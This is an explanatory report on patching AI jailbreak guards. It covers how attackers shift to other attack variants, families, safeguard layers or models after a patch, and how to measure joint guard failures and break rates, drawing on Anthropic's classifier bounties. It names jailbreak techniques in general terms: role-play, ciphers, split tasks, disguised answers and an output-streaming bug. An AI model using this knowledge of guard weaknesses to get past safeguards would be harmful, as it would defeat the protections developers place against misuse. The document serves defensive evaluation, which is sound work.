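# What attackers do after AI safeguards are patched against known jailbreaks

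## What it means to patch a guard, and where attackers can go next

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. No developer has managed to train this weakness out of a model, so many add guards. A guard is a classifier, usually a smaller AI model, that reads the main model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. When someone gets past a guard, the developer typically patches it by retraining it on examples of the jailbreak that worked. Attackers then try again, and they may fail, find another gap, or succeed only with more effort than before.

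### One request through three layers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-layer defense built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a restricted chemical. An input guard reads the request first and can block it. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its own training. If the model answers, an output guard checks the answer word by word, updating its estimate of how harmful the full answer will be, and cuts the text off once that estimate crosses a threshold. The user gets a harmful answer only if all three layers fail.

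The output guard checks only the answer, so it can miss harmful content written in a private code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input guard to block requests that try to set up such a code. They also measured each layer's effect on a random sample of prompts from a jailbreak bounty. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer, was about 16% for a model with no safety training and about 14% for one with refusal training. Adding an input guard reduced it to 2%, and using both guards reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low for a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guards. Still, the guards provided nearly all the protection on these prompts.

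Real deployments have more layers than this. Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. When a guard on its Claude Fable 5 model blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues define one as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. For their bounty, they set a more precise criterion, requiring answers to all ten set questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They have in mind a novice, who cannot check whether a scientific answer is right, needs help at many separate steps, and can do little with generalities.

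They give the example of an attacker who needs detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. With a universal jailbreak they aren't, because the trick that works on the first step works on the rest.

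A jailbreak that works on only a few tasks can still be severe. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes a score for the number of tasks a technique works on, but raters can raise a narrow technique's grade if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

### How developers patch a guard

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for patching a guard. The researchers start with a handful of successful attacks, as few as one per strategy. A language model summarises the trick in each example, then writes 1,000 new prompts for each strategy, using the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The researchers add harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of requests people sent to ChatGPT, and retrain the guard on the mixture. Finally, they reset the blocking threshold,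 the score above which the guard blocks a request, so that the system refuses no more often than it did before the patch.

Any guard stops more attacks if it blocks more of everything, so a lower attack success rate is evidence of learning only if the false alarm rate has stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues also controlled for false alarms when they tuned two guards together. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while false alarms stayed under fixed limits.

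Developers sometimes accept more false alarms in order to patch a guard quickly. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new guard. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new guard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Retraining can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology guard, produced new training data from them and retrained the guard. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

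The harmless examples used to retrain a guard deserve as much care as the attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guard to businesses, updates it. In the manual cycle, one team found an attack, analysts sorted it, annotators labelled data, and engineers retrained and released the guard. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the staff could handle three or four new threats a month. The automated replacement takes 16 to 24 hours, about two of them human work.

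Sangfor's system turns about 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique into about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. Many of the harmless samples are ordinary questions in the same disguise as the attacks, because a guard that saw the disguise only on harmful requests would learn to block anything that used it. The system then tests the current guard on the batch and shifts the mix towards the kind of mistake the guard makes, whether it lets too much through or blocks too much. In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without a human taking over. That is a good record for speed, but it shows only that the retrained guards met the company's bar for release, which is an easier test than withstanding an attacker who has seen the new guard and is trying to get past it.

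### Training each layer on the other's misses

In an ordinary patch, the developer trains every guard on the same set of jailbreaks. In one variant, the developer collects the attacks that beat the input guard and trains the output guard on them, then trains the input guard on the attacks that beat the output guard, and repeats.

The aim is to reduce the overlap between the attacks that different guards miss. Suppose two guards each check the same 100 attacks and miss 10. If both miss the same ten, ten harmful answers get through, but if they have no misses in common, none do, even though each guard's miss rate is the same in both cases.

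Image recognition offers a precedent. Classifiers trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same fragile cues, so a doctored picture that fools one often fools another. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained small groups of classifiers together, teaching each to correctly label pictures doctored to exploit the others' weaknesses. In a group of three, only 3 to 6% of the pictures that fooled one classifier also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70% under one earlier method. But the group was still weak against an attacker with full access to all its members, because the training had spread the weaknesses out without removing them. Someone attacking a guarded chatbot is between these two cases, since they can't see the guards' inner workings but can try the whole pipeline many times and see the results.

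When two layers of guards for a language model each train on the other's failures, they should come to fail on different attacks. After a few rounds, however, both may have trained on nearly the same attacks, written by the same language model from the same few examples. Both would then have a blind spot for any kind of attack missing from that collection. Buying the layers from different suppliers may not help much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

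Safeguards may also fail together because they all surround the same model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* An input that stops the model from refusing may also mislead the filters that depend on its behaviour. They tested seven safeguards on a small open model and found that no pair failed together measurably more than two separate runs of the same attack did with no safeguard present. Most of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. The shared model could still cause shared failures, but the tests neither confirmed this nor showed that the layers fail independently.

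Guards trained on the same data can still fail on different attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary guards with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activations. All were trained on the same distribution of examples, yet the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts matched an ordinary guard's less closely than two ordinary guards' scores matched each other. A guard's input seems to matter here at least as much as its training data.

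However, that comparison used stored attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a simpler probe on an older, weaker model. It separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the prompts from an adaptive attack, meaning one developed against the finished defence. I expect cross-training to have the same problem, because a layer trained on the attacks its partner missed can still miss the same new attack as its partner.

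### Three explanations for a second break

A patched system may break again because the patch left a gap open, because it created a new one, or because attackers shifted their effort elsewhere. Telling these causes apart requires running the same attacks before and after the patch, and often requires a record of what attackers were trying.

A residual gap is an existing weakness that a patch did not close. For example, a developer might patch a guard against role-play, but an encoding trick that worked before the patch still works. Anthropic's first classifiers had such gaps. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifiers missed attacks that scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces, and attacks that disguise the answer so that it means little without the question. Anthropic traced part of the problem to classifiers that judged requests and answers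 separately, and switched to a design that reads both together.

A patch can also weaken a guard against other attacks. Retraining changes how the guard scores every request, so one retrained on thousands of encoded requests might start to pass role-play requests that it used to stop. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) build guards for AI agents that act through software tools. In *FORK*, they keep earlier versions of their simulated attacker in training because, they warn, training against only the newest one can reopen older weaknesses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a guard that learned new jailbreaks and forgot very little when retested on familiar material, so the problem is avoidable in at least some settings.

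Man and colleagues also tested a guard that followed hand-written rules for explaining its refusals. Attack success was 39.3%, up from 30.3% for a guard that gave no explanation. Attackers could read the explanations too. Adding the rules wasn't a patch against a jailbreak, but the result shows that a guard can get weaker even when its training stays the same.

The remaining explanation is displacement, a shift of attackers' effort or success away from the patched attack. For example, role-play might stop working and the number of encoding attempts triple within a week, while the guard handles encoding exactly as it did before. Displacement can occur together with a residual gap, since attackers who switch methods may find a weakness that nobody had looked for. A single successful jailbreak after a patch is poor evidence of displacement, because the same person might have found it without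 the patch.

### Where attackers can go

After a patch, attackers have five places to move to. The smallest move is to another jailbreak in the same attack family, a group of jailbreaks that rely on the same idea.

| Attackers switch to another | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | The details of the attack, within one family | Peng and colleagues retrained guards on some ciphers and tested them on a different one |
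| Family | The idea behind the attack | One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests blocked every prompt with a machine-made suffix and none of 100 fluently worded ones |
| Layer | The safeguard the attack aims at | An attacker who has got past the input guard works on disguising the answer from the output guard |
| Subject | The harmful topic | Anthropic's cybersecurity guards do not cover fraud, some of which falls to other guards |
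| Model | The system under attack | Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report on Fable 5 |

Sharma and colleagues write that attackers "tend to target a system's weakest component". In their bounty, that component was the grading scheme, which participants beat with harmless-sounding rewordings and long, padded answers.

The disguises that got past Anthropic's first guards also made the model worse at difficult science questions, some much more than others. A patch can therefore help even if attackers still get through, as long as it forces them to use a clumsier method. If they switch to a weaker model instead, the patch denies them only what the stronger model could have added. In Anthropic's own tests, the stronger model added nothing for the exploit in Amazon's report.

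The word "displacement" comes from criminology, where critics of locks, cameras and similar measures have long argued that they only move crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the opposite, with the benefit spreading to places or crimes the measure had not targeted. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats these figures as a rough guide because many of the evaluations had weak designs.

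The percentages do not carry over to jailbreaks, because an attacker can try another wording in seconds, while a burglar has to find another street. The opposite effect is still worth looking for. For a guard, it would appear as a patch against one attack family that also blocks another family the developer kept out of the training data.

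## How to measure whether layers still fail together after retraining

Testers need separate figures for each attack family, before and after a patch, to see whether the patch pushed attackers to other methods or protected against more than the attacks it targeted. They also need to know which attacks get past every guard.

### Miss rates, joint failures and the dependence ratio

Suppose a developer tests two guards on a set of attacks from one family, f. Let m₁(f) be the share of those attacks that guard 1 misses, and m₂(f) the share that guard 2 misses. The joint failure rate, J(f), is the share that both miss. In a longer pipeline, mᵢ(f) is the share that layer i misses, and J(f) is the share that every layer misses.

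If the guards' misses had nothing to do with each other, J(f) would equal the miss rates multiplied together. The dependence ratio compares the actual joint failure rate with that product:

D(f) = J(f) / (m₁(f) × m₂(f))

If the guards fail independently, the ratio is 1. A ratio above 1 means they tend to miss the same attacks, and a ratio below 1 means each tends to catch what the other misses.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports one pair of layers that failed almost independently and one pair that often failed together, in a test on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might take. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time. The measured rate was 1.3%, so the ratio of measured to expected joint failures was about 0.9. Two language-model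 judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, a ratio of about 4.7. Nobody was adapting attacks to these guards, so the figures apply to that set of actions and not to a determined attacker.

Testers should calculate the ratio separately for each attack family. Suppose two guards each miss half of the attacks in one family, independently, and none in another. If the families are the same size, each guard misses 25% of the pooled attacks, and 12.5% get past both. That is twice the 6.25% expected from independent guards, so the ratio is 2. The guards look dependent only because attacks in one family are harder to catch than attacks in the other.

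Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a miss. One judge in the same study often passed an action to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Testers of Claude Fable 5 similarly have to decide whether a harmful answer from its weaker fallback model is a failure.

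The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger miss rate, because two guards can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. If one guard misses 40% of attacks, the ratio can't pass 2.5. If both miss 2%, it can reach 50. After a good patch, the ratio can therefore rise sharply even as fewer attacks get through. Users' safety depends on J(f), and the ratio is mainly a warning against multiplying miss rates together.

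### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer retrains two guards on one attack family and keeps a second family out of the training data.

| Attack family | Patch | Guard 1 misses | Guard 2 misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-on | Before | 40% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 1.67 |
| Trained-on | After | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.04% | 25 |
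| Held-out | Before | 30% | 30% | 12% | 9% | 1.33 |
| Held-out | After | 20% | 20% | 12% | 4% | 3 |

The patch works on the attack family used in retraining, cutting the joint failure rate from 20% to 1%. But the ratio of the joint failure rate to the product of the layers' miss rates rises to 25. Multiplying the new miss rates would therefore give an estimate of one break in 2,500 attacks, when the true rate is one in 100.

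Alotaibi and Ahmed use the correlation between the guards' misses, ρ, in place of the ratio. The two are linked by an exact formula:

J = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Correlation varies less when miss rates are very low. It rises from 0.36 to 0.49 on the family used in training and from 0.14 to 0.50 on the held-out family.

Both guards improve on the held-out family, but users are no better protected. Before the patch, 12 of 100 attacks beat both guards, 18 beat only guard 1 and 18 beat only guard 2. Afterwards, 12 still beat both, while 8 beat only guard 1 and 8 beat only guard 2. In the simplest case, each guard now stops ten more attacks that the other was already stopping.

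This happens with real guards too. In *Evaluate the Stack*, adding a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer cut that layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught nothing that had been getting past any combination of three judges. Almost all the actions it newly blocked came from one test set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

An attacker who can choose between the families would use the trained-on family before the patch, succeeding 20% of the time, and the held-out family after it, succeeding 12% of the time. A developer who tests only the trained-on family would report a fall of 19 percentage points, from 20% to 1%, but this attacker's success rate would fall by only 8 points. Switching families therefore cancels 11 points, or 58%, of the reported reduction.

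If the trained-on family was the attacker's best option before the patch, the general formula is:

Share of gain lost = (highest J after − trained-on J after) / (trained-on J before − trained-on J after)

In the example, this is (12 − 1) / (20 − 1), or 11/19. The held-out attacks already existed when the developer retrained the guards, so they may not be the best attacks on the new version. Suppose a fresh search finds a method that beats both guards 15% of the time. Then 14/19 of the gain, or 74%, is lost. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs about 6.7 attempts per success, compared with 5 before the patch and the 100 you would estimate from the trained-on attacks alone.

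These are worst cases, since they assume that attackers know which method works best. If attackers split their attempts evenly between the two original families, their success rate falls from 16% to 6.5%.

### Scoring every guard with blocking switched off

In a live pipeline, an attack that the input guard blocks never reaches the output guard. The output guard's record therefore covers only the attacks that the input guard missed, which are often harder to detect.

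Suppose guard 1 in the example reads inputs and guard 2 reads outputs. Before the patch, the output guard would receive 30 of every 100 held-out attacks and miss 12 of them, an apparent miss rate of 40%. After the patch, it would receive only 20 and still miss 12, or 60%. Judging by the logs, the output guard would seem to have become much worse, even though its true miss rate had fallen from 30% to 20%.

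To measure each guard's own miss rate, testers let every guard score every attack without blocking any, and apply the thresholds afterwards. They can get the correct joint failure rate from live logs, because an attack that beats both guards gets through whether or not the guards are blocking. But they can't get the output guard's own miss rate from those logs, so they can't calculate the dependence ratio either.

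Testing an output guard requires an answer to each attack, but the model will refuse some attacks. Testers can count the model's refusals as a separate layer and get the missing answers from a version without refusal training, though that version may word its answers differently. They also need a rule for scoring blocks that come late in an answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tested guards on stored jailbreaks, they graded the whole answer but counted the attack as stopped if the guard flagged the answer at any point. They note that this may understate attack success. If a guard flagged only the last line, the attack would count as stopped even though the user had already read the rest.

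Scoring stored attacks shows which ones every guard misses, but it may understate what an attacker can do by targeting the whole pipeline. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately, with attacks made for each one, 47% of harmful requests could get past every safeguard. When they attacked all six together, 57% got through. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the model's answer, so later layers received different text than in the separate tests. Of the six combinations they tried on this model, five had enough successful attacks for a useful comparison, and in all five the separate tests underestimated how many requests would get through.

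### A fair test of the old guards against the new

The developer should keep a working copy of the old guards and freeze the new ones during the test. Both versions need thresholds that give the same false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests they block.

The old and new guards should have equal block rates on traffic like the developer's own, not just on a convenient set of harmless prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set one detector's threshold to block 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold blocked between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests, but in production one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%.

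The match should also cover the whole pipeline, because a harmless request fails if any layer blocks it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When the safeguards ran separately, 60% of the prompts were blocked by at least one of them. The assembled pipeline blocked 83%, including many that no safeguard had blocked on its own.

With thresholds matched, testers can compare detection separately for each attack family. An average across families could hide losses on some behind a gain on another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples could improve its coverage of one attack family and weaken its coverage of others.

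#### Holding out whole families

Some attack families must stay out of the patch's training data entirely. Peng and colleagues tested their retrained guards on new variants of familiar attacks, which is an easier test.

A guard can do well on familiar material by recognising where a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless text, then measured how often they scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt. One classifier did so 99.6% of the time on fresh samples from the same collections. When he left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means about 22 times as many errors. Part of the reason is that collections have recognisable formats. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy.

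Fomin held out collections, but one attack family can appear in several of them, so a test of a patch has to remove the family from every collection. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does this strictly, keeping the held-out family out of both the training data and the examples in the detectors' prompts. It also removes harmless sessions from the same computers as the held-out attacks, because those sessions could reveal the setting. Tests of chatbot guards need the same care. If a developer trains a guard on harmless questions in a particular cipher, the guard has already seen that cipher, even if every attack that uses it is held out.

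The guard's earlier training may have included the held-out family, which would make its absolute miss rate misleadingly low. The change in miss rate from the old guard to the new one would still measure the patch's effect, if the patch is the only difference between them.

Holding out an attack family from training doesn't always reveal a weakness. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training, with no false alarms. But all four families were ways to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and they may have been similar enough for the detector to recognise the unseen ones. Jailbreak families such as role-play and encoding have less in common, so this result is weak evidence that a detector trained on some of them would catch the others.

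#### Attacking both versions afresh

Held-out families contain only existing attacks, but real attackers will adapt their attacks to the current guard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

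Both the old and the new guards need to face fresh attacks. If experts spend a month attacking the new guards while the old guards face only a stored collection of attacks, the patch will look worse than it is. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) shows one way to keep effort equal when comparing defences: it assumes the same attacker capabilities throughout and gives every attack within a group the same number of queries to the target model.

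An attack's starting point matters as much as its query limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed began each attack on a safeguard with prompts that already worked on the unprotected model, then searched further. This was realistic, but it meant the protected versions were searched more than the unprotected one, so they warn that the unprotected success rate is a minimum. In a test of a patch, attackers should start with the same prompts and the same knowledge of how the guard works for both the patched and unpatched guards.

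Using one search method is also not enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best guard let through 3% of attacks from a method that recombined stock sentences. It let through 19% from a second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, although that method used only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Results also vary by chance, so each search needs several runs. On one model, their first two runs suggested a clear result that disappeared when they added a third.

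Equal effort is harder to arrange with people. Partway through their series of tests, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top bounty to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. The bounty probably became better at finding jailbreaks, so a difference between systems tested before and after could come partly from these changes.

#### Running new attacks on the old guards

When an attack beats the new safeguards, testers should run the same prompts against the old ones. If the attack beats those too, it used a gap that the patch left open. If the old safeguards stop it, the patch may have opened the gap.

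A prompt tuned to one version of the guards will often do worse on another, so prompts that attackers tuned to the new guards may fail on the old ones even if the patch didn't weaken the guards against the whole family of attacks. To show that it did, testers also need to search the old guards with equal effort. If that search finds attacks from the same family just as easily, the patch changed which prompts work but didn't make the family more dangerous.

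Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how misleading separate searches can be. One of their safeguards sends several scrambled copies of a prompt to the model and uses the majority response. On one model, attacks succeeded 15% of the time without the safeguard and 50% with it, so the safeguard appeared to more than triple the success rate. They then reran the prompts from the protected test, and 42% succeeded without the safeguard, compared with 53% with it. Most of the original difference arose because the search against the protected model had found stronger prompts. The remaining 11-point difference could have been chance.

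Safeguards can do harm, so testers should check whether results got worse as well as whether they improved. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that every defence it tested against single-message attacks did worse than no defence in at least one test, and that the largest effect in the study was for the worse.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) examines a similar problem in software security, which is whether another exploit succeeds after a repair has stopped the original one. Such an exploit proves that the repaired program is still vulnerable, but someone has to try it on the unrepaired program to learn whether the weakness existed before the repair.

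### Measuring effort when breaks are rare

Testers may find only a handful of breaks in months of work against strong guards, so a success rate per attack is hard to estimate. A common alternative is the number of breaks per thousand queries, which Cunningham and colleagues used for four classifier systems. They counted a break, which they call a high-risk vulnerability, when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

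The total number of queries also needs a definition. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to leave out people using their access for other things.

With so few breaks, chance has a large effect on the measured rate. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, which applies when rare events occur independently at a steady rate. If the expected number of breaks is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. When a tester sees k breaks, a 95% interval for μ runs from the value that would produce k or more breaks only 2.5% of the time to the value that would produce k or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For a single break, it runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives rates, reported here per million queries.

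| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Breaks | Queries | Breaks per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One guard reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Small guard first, larger guard second | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe first, then probe and guard combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

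The last system's rate is little more than a quarter of the first's, but the intervals overlap heavily. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the two systems directly. Together they had 14 breaks, and the last system received 22% of the queries. If they were equally hard to break, the last system would have had at most one break about 15% of the time. The counts suggest that the newer system is harder to break, but chance could explain the difference.

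Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if each query were an independent chance of a break, but one skilled person may use the same trick in several successful attacks. Testers can reduce the problem by counting distinct methods or by comparing results person by person.

Hours to the first break are easier to relate to how long an attacker would keep trying. Cunningham and colleagues' participants reported their own hours, and the single break in the last system took 30. This figure depends heavily on the number of breaks, because the fastest of 13 will usually come sooner than a lone one, even if all of them were equally hard to find. An average over successful attackers also leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. Total hours are a useful check. Red-teamers, the people paid to attack the system, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system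 and found that one break.

If a test finds no breaks, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true break rate. If the expected number of breaks is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. Zero breaks in n attempts therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. For example, a tester would need about 160,000 queries without a break to show that a new guard's rate was below 18.7 per million.

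Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of seven safeguards stopped all 300 attacks on their more resistant model, which puts the success rate below about 1%. They describe this as finding no successful attack within the search budget rather than as a measured zero. The 300 attacks were three runs on the same 100 requests, so if the repeat runs added little new information, the upper limit is closer to 3%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

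Measuring joint failures takes particularly large samples. In the invented example, the retrained guards each miss 2% of the attacks they were trained on, so if they failed independently, both would miss one attack in 2,500. If a tester runs 300 attacks and none gets past both guards, the joint failure rate could still be 1%, which would make the dependence ratio 25. The lost gain is just as hard to estimate. If 12 of 100 held-out attacks succeed after the patch, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 20%, and a true rate of 20% would mean the attacker had lost nothing.

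### Evaluating a patching process

A test of frozen guards measures what one patch achieved. In deployment the developer will patch again, so a jailbreak matters less if the attacker can use it only briefly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how to test the whole process. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

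An imaginary developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. The training data includes jailbreaks detected by the output classifiers, reported online or submitted by bounty hunters. Red-teamers try to get answers to a collection of harmful requests. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. In a separate test, the developer estimates how long a banned user would need to get a new account, then adds that time to the curve.

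If the developer patched only once a day, the test would exaggerate the danger of a universal jailbreak, which in this paper means an automatic or very easy way to turn any question into one that gets an unrestricted answer. A red-teamer could find one in the morning and work through the entire collection before the next patch. A novice trying to cause large-scale harm could use only a few answers that day, because they would spend the rest of it on other work. The developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after a red-teamer has obtained N answers, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of answers a real attacker could benefit from in a day, which is three in the worked safety case.

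Some invented numbers show what the curve would capture. Suppose the collection has 30 requests and a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after 20 hours. If the guards never change, they can then get answers to all 30 almost at once. If the guards are patched after every three answers, they need nine more working jailbreaks. At five hours each, the total is 65 hours. If a ten-minute change of wording is enough each time, the total is 21.5 hours. The test doesn't require anyone to classify the attacker's next move, because the total includes the time spent switching to another variant, family or layer.

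When jailbreaks are rare, the result may depend on one person's luck. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer edit each discovered jailbreak into several variations, give them to different red-teamers, and treat each as a separate hypothetical scenario. This gives a steadier estimate of what happens after a discovery, but does little to show how often discoveries occur, since all the variations come from the same one.

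The developer then converts the delays into risk. A novice making Q requests a day to an unguarded model would reach the r-th request after r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes an extra E(r) days, reaching it takes r/Q + E(r) days. Clymer and colleagues combine this delay with estimates of how long novices would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the curves of time against answers are firmer evidence than the final risk figure.

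The process also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues likewise assume that a developer can identify harmful answers after the model has given them. But a real attacker has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, and one that the output classifiers miss and nobody reports would survive the daily patch. The attacker could then collect three answers a day for weeks. A more realistic test would patch only the jailbreaks that the developer's own monitoring had found, after the delay typical of deployment. Even then, patching would do little against harms that need only a few answers, for which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify.

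## Anthropic's first jailbreak bounties, 2024 to 2025

Between 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack three versions of its safeguards. The first version withstood a two-month bounty. Anthropic then retrained the safeguards to refuse fewer harmless requests, and attackers broke the new version within a week. The two rounds differed in almost everything that could affect the result, so they are only weak evidence that attackers found another way in after a patch.

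### The prototype bounty of 2024

Anthropic opened the first round with an announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. Applications closed on 16 August 2024. Anthropic and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including university researchers, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and asked them to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

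Nobody recorded the participants' hours, so the researchers estimated them from usage logs. They divided the logs into fixed blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. They chose the block length that gave totals closest to the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcements corresponds to the bottom of that interval. The true figure could be lower, because the estimate was fitted to the survey answers and participants may have overstated their hours.

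To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question and listed the details that often appeared. Another model then counted how many of those details a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it had at least half as many as the unguarded model's answers had on average. For most of the bounty, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

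None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant passed on six across all their reports. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. When the researchers required half as much detail as the unguarded model gave, only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different set of ten questions might have produced a different result.

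One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software bug. The output guard correctly flagged an answer, but the system kept sending up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of words) afterward. Retraining the guard would not have fixed this.

Participants tried role-play, encodings, text hidden in images, gradually escalating conversations, and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts. The highest scores mostly went to harmless rewordings and padded answers. The unguarded model averaged 9.2 out of 12, and one answer to a question about a toxin scored 8 even though the prompt never mentioned the toxin. Some passing answers were therefore less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. Several well-known jailbreaks that work on unguarded models did not appear in the successful reports.

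The prototype resisted jailbreaks, but it also refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to release.

### Retraining the guards to refuse less

Anthropic's next change was broader than a patch and was meant mainly to reduce false alarms. The researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless topics used to generate training data. They also trained on more examples, disguised them in more ways and reset the thresholds. To save computing power, they built the guards from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one used for the prototype.

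Sharma and colleagues found that including the harmless topics made the guards over 40% more robust. This was probably because the guards became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so their thresholds could be stricter without more false alarms.

Anthropic trained one set of new guards to cover the same CBRN material as the prototype. It refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic and stopped more of a random sample of prompts from the bounty than the prototype did. However, nobody in the bounty had attacked the new guards.

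A second set of guards covered only chemical weapons. To test them, the researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts from published methods, techniques found in internal testing, and transformations such as translation and ciphers. They discarded prompts that failed even on a model trained to help with any request. According to Anthropic, the remaining attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the guards in place. Some used methods missing from the guards' training data, so the test also measured how the guards handled unfamiliar attacks.

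The guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The effect on specialists was much larger. The guards wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

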